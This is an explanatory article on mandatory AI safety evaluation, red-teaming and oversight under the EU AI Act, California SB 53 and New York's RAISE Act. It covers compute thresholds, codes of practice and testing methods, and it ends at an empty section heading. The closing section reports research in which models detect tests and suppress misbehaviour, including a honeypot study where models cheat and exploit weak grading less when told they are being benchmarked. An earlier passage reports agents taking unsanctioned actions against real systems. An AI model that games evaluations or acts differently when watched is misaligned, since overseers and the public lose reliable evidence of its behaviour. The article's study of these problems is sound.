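# Mandatory safety evaluation, red-teaming and human oversight in national AI policy

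## What governments are asking for, and of whom

Mandatory AI safety rules are legal duties that governments place, or propose to place, on the organisations that build and use artificial intelligence. The rules vary a good deal between countries, but most draw on the same five duties. *Safety evaluation* is structured testing of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether people can stop it. In *adversarial testing*, or red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model fail or cause harm. *Human oversight* is a duty to ensure that people can understand, override or stop an AI system. *Traceability* is the ability to establish afterwards which model, version, data and company were behind an output or an accident. *Liability* determines who pays for harm.

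These duties fall on different organisations and start at different times. A made-up case shows where each one lands.

### From the training run to the emergency room

Suppose a company in California rents chips from a cloud company to train a large general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many distinct tasks and that other firms can build into their own products. A medical-software firm in Munich licenses the model, trains it further on emergency-room records, and sells the result under its own name as a tool that ranks incoming patients by urgency. A hospital in Lyon buys the tool, and a triage nurse there reads the rankings. This supply chain consists of a compute provider, a developer, a firm that adapts the model, a deployer (the organisation that uses the system in its work) and a user.

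Governments ask the least of cloud companies. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of computing clusters to check who their customers were. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules for the most capable ("frontier") models by the Washington think tank CSIS, found no such duty in the later state bills. European legislators never considered one.

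Evaluation and adversarial testing fall on the developer. EU law calls the developer a "provider" once it places its model on the EU market, and the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers providers wherever they have their offices, including in California. EU law treats the most capable models, judged largely by the computing power used to train them, as carrying "systemic risk". For these models, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires the developer to carry out evaluations using state-of-the-art methods and to conduct and document adversarial testing. That duty has applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists other duties, including notifying the Commission and reporting incidents. The Act does not specify who must run the tests, as CSIS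 points out, so the developer can use its own staff.

The Munich firm is also a provider, but of a system, so what matters is how the system is used. The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes emergency patient triage. According to draft guidelines covered in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, a tool like this one can also be high-risk if it is itself a product, such as a medical device, that already needs a third-party safety assessment.

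Either way, the human oversight rules in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* require the firm to design the tool so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The firm can build some of these measures into the software and specify others for the hospital to carry out. The nurse has no legal duty of their own under the Act, which places its obligations on organisations in the supply chain. If the hospital puts its own name on the tool, however, it counts as the provider and takes on the provider's obligations, according to the copy of Article 25 in *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

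None of this binds the Munich firm yet. The EU postponed its high-risk rules in an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). According to the National Law Review, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. So in December 2026 the law requires the California company to attack its own model and document the results, while the oversight rules for the tool that ranks patients are at least a year away.

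Suppose the tool puts a patient with a heart attack near the bottom of the queue, and the patient dies. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers any malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death. An investigator will want to know whether the fault lay in the original model, the Munich firm's extra training, or the hospital's use of the ranking. Each of the three organisations holds part of the answer, and traceability duties are meant to let investigators put those parts together. That depends on the organisations having kept their records. CSIS reports that the EU Act requires records to be kept for ten years, while the other frameworks it compared typically require the life of the model plus five years.

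The AI Act does not specify who compensates the family, and legislators elsewhere are still arguing about it. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists inadequate liability and redress among ten gaps in the country's framework. In the United States, a draft federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

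### Regulating a model and regulating a system

Rules for models depend on what the model can do, while rules for systems depend on how the system is used. The California company must test its model because of what it might be able to do in anyone's hands. The Munich firm must provide for oversight because its tool ranks emergency patients, and it would have to do so even if the underlying software were quite simple.

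The case for regulating models rests on where their capabilities come from. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) argue that training fixes a model's capabilities, that every product built on the model inherits them, and that no single product reveals them. The Lyon hospital has no reason to ask whether the model inside its triage tool could help someone break into a power station, and no way to find out. Testing the model directly can reveal such capabilities. Schwab and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. In July 2026, UK AISI disclosed nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

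The case for regulating systems starts from the fact that much of the harm depends on the setting. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) argues that the worth of a system in public services depends on its data, its performance where it will be used, and the process around it. The California model could pass every test for weapons and hacking risk and still misjudge elderly patients, because the Munich firm's records came mostly from younger patients.

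A further, political argument for system rules is that a government can inspect its own hospitals far more easily than it can compel a laboratory on another continent. Anton Leicht, a critic of the EU's approach whose argument Schwab and colleagues examine, concludes that countries without a frontier developer should concentrate on how organisations deploy AI. Leicht points to the EU Act's repeated delays and argues that its enforcement against frontier developers looks fragile. However, the July 2026 postponement affected the rules for high-risk systems, which are the part of the Act closest to what Leicht recommends.

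Schwab and colleagues argue that obligations on developers and obligations on users cannot simply replace each other, and the triage example supports this. A nurse's oversight will not reveal a hacking capability, and a laboratory in California cannot foresee who will walk into an emergency room in Lyon. In practice, most countries have put more emphasis on regulating use. Across the twenty jurisdictions in the study, prohibitions address what somebody does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. Rules about conduct can be enforced only after somebody breaks them, so enforcement tends to come after the harm.

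The EU regulates both AI models and their uses. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws aimed at frontier models, while other state laws deal with particular uses. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' frontier laws. Britain has no statute for frontier models and relies on existing regulators in each sector.

### The ladder of legal force

Announcements about AI testing often sound alike whatever their legal standing, so it pays to ask what happens to a company that ignores one.

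| Instrument | Example | If a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | America's AI Action Plan (July 2025), with more than 90 actions for government | Nothing; a strategy sets the government's own priorities |
| Guidance | The AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency | Nothing |
| Voluntary accord | The White House accord of 29 September 2026 | No legal penalty; Trump called the accord "morally binding" |
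| Procurement condition | Testing or documentation as a term of selling to the state | It loses the government's business |
| Bill | The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress | Nothing, unless it becomes law |
| Binding law | Article 55 of the EU AI Act; California's SB 53 | Legal enforcement, once the duty applies |

The legal force of a policy is a poor guide to its level of detail. Prabhakar and colleagues observe that voluntary guidance can explain a practice more fully than a statute, which may create a duty and leave later rules to set out how it works. Article 55 of the EU AI Act is broadly worded, and the detail is in a Code of Practice that developers may choose whether to sign. Signatories commit to evaluation by outside parties, except where a model resembles one already judged safe or where they cannot find qualified experts. The Act contains no such requirement,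 and CSIS records industry complaints that the Code goes beyond it.

The White House accord is voluntary, so a company that broke its commitments under it would break no law. Donald Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. They also report that the text allows that it may later make sense to write these steps into law. The accord originally had no dates, but in December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Few statutes move as quickly. However, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their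 work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

Bills call for the most caution because testing duties are often removed before they pass. New York's RAISE Act originally required third-party evaluation, but the signed version does not. California legislators added the same duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final text. Illinois kept it in SB 315, which is now law. Even a bill that passes intact may not take effect quickly. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after enactment, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the Act's biggest problem.

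Procurement requirements are unusual because they bind by contract and apply only to firms that want to sell to the state. They may put enough pressure on a company with large government customers to make it comply.

Schwab and colleagues looked at individual provisions, whereas most surveys count whole laws, and found that only 22 percent of the provisions related to general-purpose AI were in binding law.

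### How testing returned to the agenda, 2023–2026

In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which directed federal agencies to act on AI safety and security and set the computing threshold that most US state bills still use. Days later Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments signed a declaration about the risks of frontier systems. The EU's AI Act, which is legally binding, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later.

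Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and replaced it with one about removing barriers to AI development. The following month, the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris summit. Both governments also removed the word "safety" from the names of their testing institutes. By contrast, some American states passed AI safety laws. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act in December. That same month, a federal order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

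Anthropic's Mythos model brought testing back onto the agenda in Washington. Anthropic restricted its release in April 2026; the model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. The White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration was considering an order requiring such models to be "proven safe" before release. According to CSIS, the June order was voluntary and offered companies a way to give the government early access to their models, though the government also restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models that month. Meanwhile, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the developers that had agreed to testing before release.

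By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals before it: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation regime and would let the government block a dangerous model. Hashim and colleagues regard SAFE and MONITOR as the strongest AI bills yet. None is law, and only SAFE has sponsors from both parties.

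Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in November that UK AISI depends on companies' goodwill for access to unreleased models, and that the government has no power to halt a deployment. In December Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected calls for compulsory independent testing. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he argued that a country acting alone could lose access to technology that others develop. The EU also depends on foreign frontier developers, but it still imposes a testing duty on those that sell in its market. Britain is a smaller market, and it is hard to say whether a developer would give it up to avoid a test, since no British government has yet required one.

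## Which models and uses the rules cover

Each of these duties applies only to certain models, companies or uses. Legislators have set the limits according to the computation used to train a model, its developer's revenue, the model's performance in tests, and what people use a system for. Because the limits differ between jurisdictions, the same model can face heavy duties in the European Union and none in California.

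### Counting the computation

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It suits legislators because developers have to budget for chips before training starts, so they know the rough total before anyone can test the finished model. Compute also tracks capability reasonably well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, calls it a useful proxy because models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks.

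The lower of the EU's two compute thresholds, 10^23 operations, helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts if its training took at least that much compute and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The threshold is only indicative, so a smaller model can still qualify if it is general enough, and a larger one can fall outside if it does a single job such as weather modelling. Fairly small models reach this threshold. The guidelines' eight worked examples have between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, according to *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* (PPC Land). Developers of such models must mostly provide technical documentation,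 a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

The EU's testing duties start at the upper threshold, which is a hundred times the lower one. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use the higher threshold from Biden's executive order, 10^26 operations.

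A short formula gives a good estimate of where a language model falls:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two (a multiplication and an addition) are needed when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program calculates how to correct the model's errors.

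Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations. This is 3.6 times the EU's upper threshold and a little over a third of California's. The developer would have to stop training after about 4 trillion tokens to stay below the EU threshold, and would need about 42 trillion to reach California's. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is about this size, and Epoch AI puts its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

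These thresholds measure the total number of operations used in training, which is easily confused with speed. CSIS, for example, defines FLOPs as "floating-point operations per second", which is how engineers rate chips. The number of chips affects only how long training takes. A cluster that performs 4 × 10^18 operations per second would train the example model in about 104 days, and a cluster half as fast would take about 208. The model would cross the EU threshold either way, because its training would use the same 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

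The formula covers only the main training run, so it tends to give a minimum. The European Commission's *Recital 111* also counts other work that improves a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. SB 53 likewise adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the total. (For firms that modify somebody else's model, the EU has a separate one-third rule.)

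### How many models are over the lines

Epoch has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations. The newest date from mid-2025, so the true number today must be higher. Only two have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26). Epoch labels the Opus estimate speculative and thinks the real figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so it is unclear whether the model crossed California's 10^26 threshold.

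Most developers do not publish their training compute. Epoch can calculate it from a model's size and the amount of training data, or from the hardware and the training time. When it lacks those details, it often estimates compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size can change whether a model falls above or below a threshold. Epoch's figure for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25, and 2.2 times that would exceed California's threshold. Epoch rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision and gives no figure for eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It lists another 22 models that it believes are below 10^25, but it cannot rule out that they are above it.

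Regulators therefore depend heavily on what developers tell them. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for systemic risk, or after the developer learns that it will. The duty to notify can arise during training. If a developer failed to notify the Commission, the Commission could still designate the model as posing systemic risk, but outside estimates like Epoch's would often be too rough to prove that the model had met the condition.

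### Why a fixed number goes out of date

The EU defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, which a model must match or exceed. Its compute threshold, however, is fixed at 10^25 floating-point operations, and the most advanced models are now well above it. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed its duties would fall on only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the threshold suited a time when only a handful of models exceeded it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028.

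Developers are also learning to get more out of less compute, so a capable model can stay below the threshold. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, for example, took about 10^24 operations to train, but in Epoch's accuracy check its benchmark scores suggested 4.6 times as much. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told a publication of the law firm Pinsent Masons that large numbers of models were probably above the threshold, and that DeepSeek had shown developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute.

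LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists distillation among the techniques that undermine compute thresholds. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, giving it much of the large model's skill with a fraction of the computation. Recital 111 counts the computation used to generate synthetic data but does not mention the far larger amount used to train the original model.

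A "reasoning" model works through a problem at length before it answers, and a user can often get better answers by letting it work longer. This computation doesn't count towards the threshold because it takes place after deployment, so two models with the same training compute can differ a lot in what they can do. Epoch declines to estimate the training compute of reasoning models from their benchmark scores for much the same reason.

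The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and Article 51 instructs it to do so when necessary. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supports a revision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The official text, consolidated to 27 July 2026, still has 10^25. Raising the threshold would release ordinary models from duties meant for frontier models, but capable models that need little compute would still escape those duties, if anything in greater numbers.

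### Designation: the EU's way around its own number

In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

Besides compute, the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the kinds of input and output a model handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and the number of people who use it. The European Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the Union have access to it, according to the copy of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Commission's guidance on AI agents says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. A small distilled model that runs for hours with access to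 a company's computers could therefore come under the testing duties, if the Commission chose to act.

Developers can contest a systemic-risk classification. If a model is above the threshold, its developer can argue that it is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the classification stands unless the Commission accepts the argument. If the Commission designated the model, the developer must wait six months before requesting a reassessment and must give new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

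Designation answers most of the objections to a fixed threshold in principle, but it works one model at a time and depends on officials noticing a model, gathering evidence and being willing to defend the decision. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an internal Commission document listed further rules on the designation criteria among the tasks to de-prioritise in 2026. This suggests that, for now, the compute threshold will mostly determine which models the rules cover.

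### Revenue and tested capability

California's SB 53 sets thresholds for both training compute and company revenue. Any developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish a transparency report when it releases the model. Only "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including their affiliates' revenue, must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. New York uses the same revenue threshold.

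A revenue test spares universities and small firms, and accountants can check it, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A start-up could raise several billion dollars from investors, train one of the most capable models in the world and sell nothing for two years. Under SB 53 it would have to publish a transparency report but not a safety framework. The EU's systemic-risk classification has no exemption for low revenue.

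Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would cover any model, regardless of compute, that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that pose serious risks to national security, the economy or public health and safety. A risk board based at NIST would write the tests and update them periodically, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). Covered developers would have to give the National Security Agency access before release. The law firm thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in its current form before the congressional session ends.

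A capability threshold is in principle the best of the measures for models, since legislators are worried about capability and compute is only a proxy for it. It would cover a cheap, distilled model that could break into power stations but not a huge, harmless one. However, a developer has to test its model to find out whether the law applies, even if it turns out not to. The answer could also change whenever the board revised its tests. The phrase "could be modified" is broad, so a developer would have to judge what strangers might turn its model into, which is especially hard if anyone can download it. A low compute threshold could be useful as a first filter, with capability tests deciding which models above it carry the full duties.

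### Which harms count

American legislators have set a high threshold for the harms that developers of covered models must look for. Under SB 53, a risk counts as catastrophic if it is material and foreseeable and if a single incident involving a frontier model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Across the state measures that CSIS compared, the threshold for deaths ranges from 50 to 100. All of them cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Most also cover a model escaping its developer's control.

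The EU defines systemic risks as those that are specific to the most advanced capabilities, can spread at scale through the products built on a model, and have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission listed cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights as risks that developers of the most advanced models must address.

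A campaign could use a model that is unusually good at changing people's political opinions to send misleading messages to ten million voters. A developer in the EU would have to assess that risk in advance, but SB 53 would not treat it as catastrophic because it involves no deaths or property damage. SB 53's single-incident rule also excludes harm that builds up gradually, such as thousands of small frauds that together cost more than a billion dollars.

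The American definition is easier to apply after a disaster, when investigators can count the casualties. It is less precise before release, because a developer has to forecast whether its model might contribute to enough casualties to pass the threshold of 50. The EU's definition covers more, but developers and regulators have to argue about when manipulation becomes "significant".

### Lists of uses, and when the EU's takes effect

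Rules for high-risk systems apply regardless of compute or revenue. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas, which INNOQ's *High-Risk AI Systems* summarises as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Systems can also qualify as high-risk through Annex I, which covers regulated products such as medical devices. Even software that reasons from rules written by human experts can count as an AI system, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

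Most systems fall outside the list. The Commission estimated when preparing its original proposal that 85 percent of AI systems would face no requirements under the Act. Some listed systems are also exempt if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, states in *High-risk AI systems* that this exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The triage tool from Munich would be unlikely to qualify because it evaluates individual patients' health.

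A list of uses also needs updating, and the Commission must review Annex III every year. It can add a use after a new kind of product appears, but the high-risk duties don't apply to that product until the use is added.

Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for regulated products, but the EU postponed them. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) identifies the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) dates its publication to 24 July, nine days before the first deadline. The current dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and, for older models, from its answers to frequently asked questions.

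| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties; transparency rules for chatbots and AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
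| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI inside regulated products |

The Omnibus thus gave makers of Annex III systems another 16 months and makers of regulated products another 12.

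## What a safety evaluation has to test

Once a model is over a threshold, its developer has to find out what harm it could do. The EU sets out this duty in a short article of binding law and explains it in a much longer voluntary code. California and New York let each developer write its own testing plan, but require the developer to publish and follow it. Neither approach specifies a score at which a model fails.

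### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to evaluate the model, including by attacking it; assess and reduce the systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and the machines it runs on from theft and intrusion. No other jurisdiction that Schwab and colleagues mapped legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

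The evaluations must follow standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. However, Mills (2026) points out in *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* that the EU has not specified which methods would meet this requirement, and that no settled standards exist yet.

The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice fills some of this gap. Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Suppose the California company from the triage example has signed it and wants to release a new model in Europe. The company starts by identifying risks. It must consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. It must also look for others, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights.

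For each risk, the company writes scenarios, such as a criminal gang using the model to break into a hospital's network. It then tests whether the model could do what each scenario requires of it. It combines the results with other evidence, including incident databases and expert opinion, to estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

Next, the company compares the estimate with risk tiers it set in advance, which are defined by measurable capabilities. One tier might begin where the model can get through a simulated company network without help. If the model falls into a tier the company has called unacceptable, the company adds safeguards and evaluates it again, and may release it only when every risk is acceptable. The company sends two documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It describes the whole process in its safety framework,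 and in the model report, it argues that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The Code also requires the company to decide who is responsible for all this. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses this commitment, which divides the work into overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the owners, and providing assurance. The people responsible must get enough staff, money, information and computing power. A testing team with too little computing power can do only a few runs and may miss what the model can do.

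The Commission presumes that a company that signs and follows the Code meets the corresponding duties in the Act. A signatory that skipped its evaluations would lose this benefit. The Act reserves the term "presumption of conformity" for harmonised European standards, but lets developers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until such a standard exists. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission how it does so.

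Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, and as of January 2026 Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either. The "more than 180 organizations" that Xinhua mentions signed a different code, on the transparency of AI-generated content.

The AI Office gained enforcement powers in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August, with additional questions about Article 55 for those with systemic-risk models. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

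### Frameworks that developers write for themselves

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that sets out how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model.

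These laws resemble the EU's Code more than the politics behind them would suggest. CSIS compared nine policy frameworks and found the same four measures in all of them: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing the risk and taking steps to reduce it. They differ mainly in who reads the safety framework and how binding it is.

| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
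|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary way of meeting a binding duty | Law, in force | Law, not yet in effect |
| Who chooses the risk thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| What the framework must contain | The steps of a set process | The developer's "approach" to each topic | Its handling of each topic "in detail" |
| Who sees the framework | The AI Office; the public gets a summary in some cases | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions |

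California's approach comes from a report that Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that policymakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own risk management, since they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose evidence that government can check and use in later laws.

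The drawback is that the law punishes companies for breaking promises but doesn't require them to make ambitious ones. A company that promises twelve kinds of test and runs eleven has broken the law, while one that promises three and runs three may have complied. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation in California, and in New York up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the company to promise less. A supporter could reply that the public can compare frameworks, and that a company with an obviously thin one will have to explain itself to customers, journalists and legislators. New York's demand for detail should help. Ziosi's co-authors think the level of detail is one of the questions California must settle early.

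### What the tests can show

A capability test gives a model a difficult task and measures whether it succeeds. To test hacking, UK AISI uses "cyber ranges", simulated networks that resemble real ones. A tester gives an AI agent a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and the agent works towards it by itself over many steps. If the agent succeeds, that is good evidence that the model has the skill, at least under those conditions. Failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the skill, because better tools, a clearer prompt or a hundred more attempts might have produced a success.

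How much a model helps a criminal depends not only on its capability but also on what the criminal could already do with textbooks and a search engine. A human uplift study measures how much the model adds. Suppose a developer asks 100 biology students to plan a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles a step in making a weapon. Half can use the model and half have only a search engine. Ten succeed with the model and five without it, so the measured uplift is 10 percentage points. The usual 95 percent margin of error is about 14 points either way, so the true uplift could be anywhere from nothing to 24 points. With 1,000 students the margin would shrink to about 4 points, but few developers could recruit that many for each release. The students also stand in for people nobody can ethically recruit, such as trained terrorists.

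Neither test accounts for the protections around a released model. In a safeguard test, people try to get past the model's refusals and filters. A successful attack proves that these can be bypassed, and the time it took gives some idea of how much effort a criminal would need. If every attack fails, the tester has learned only that those attackers could not get through in the time they had.

Controllability tests check whether a model stays within its instructions, accepts correction and stops when told to. These tests can miss misbehaviour because it may be rare. If a model behaves well in all 122 runs of a test, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 2.4 percent, because a model with that rate would pass about one time in twenty ((1 − 0.024)^122 ≈ 0.05). A company that gave such a model 10,000 tasks a day could expect about 240 of them to go wrong.

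The tests measure different things, so a developer could truthfully report good results on one while skipping another. The Code lists benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies among the methods that signatories may need. SB 53 lets each developer choose its methods in its own framework.

### A test without a pass mark

Article 55 requires an evaluation but doesn't specify what result would make a model too dangerous to release. Under the Code, each signatory sets its own limit. For example, two companies might build models that each complete 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks. If one had set its limit at 50 percent and the other at 70 percent, only the first would have to add safeguards before release. Both would be following the Code, even though their models are equally dangerous.

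New York came closer to setting a pass mark. The version of RAISE that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The governor and legislators removed the prohibition while negotiating the final text. China sets numerical pass marks, though mostly for the content of chatbot output.

There are decent reasons not to put a number in the law. Nobody knows what score on a hacking test corresponds to an intolerable risk of a real attack, and the answer depends on the safeguards around the model. Developers and testers also keep changing the tests, so a fixed score would go out of date, as the EU's compute threshold has. Making developers set criteria in advance partly makes up for the lack of a legal number. A company that has written "50 percent" into its framework can't quietly raise the limit to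 60 percent on release day.

A developer can, however, change its framework first. New York law requires it to publish and justify any material change within 30 days, and California has a similar rule. These rules make a lowered standard public but don't prohibit it. The Code's exemption from outside evaluation for "similarly safe" models adds to the problem, because a lenient judgment about one model can carry over to the next.

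Regulators could narrow these differences without setting a numerical limit in law. The AI Office now receives signatories' frameworks and model reports, so it can see which company has chosen the loosest limit for a given risk and ask why. The duty would still require little if every company had chosen a loose limit.

### Models that know they are being tested

A pass mark would be useful only if the score measured how the model behaves outside the test. Mills cites research by OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation company Apollo Research, which found that frontier models can detect tests and suppress dangerous outputs during them.

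Telling a model that it is being tested can greatly change how it behaves. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment from November 2026 that gave Anthropic's models a "honeypot", a task built to tempt them into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the prompt included a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of attempts without it and 53 percent with it.

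The result could badly mislead someone choosing between models. On a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time and the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, about 30 percent. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark with an unintended flaw. peralice suspects that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5, and that it is mainly better at spotting traps.

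This work took a few days, peralice calls it very tentative, and the before-and-after comparison used a single environment. It also suggests a remedy, which is for testers to run the same task with and without a cue and report the gap. If the gap is large, a regulator can learn little about ordinary use from the lower figure. A small gap is only mildly reassuring, since the model may have recognised the test without a cue. Tasks with accidental flaws, like the one in the programming benchmark, are harder to recognise as traps. The Code's requirement to monitor a model after release is a further check, though by then the public is exposed.

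### Weak elicitation and worn-out benchmarks

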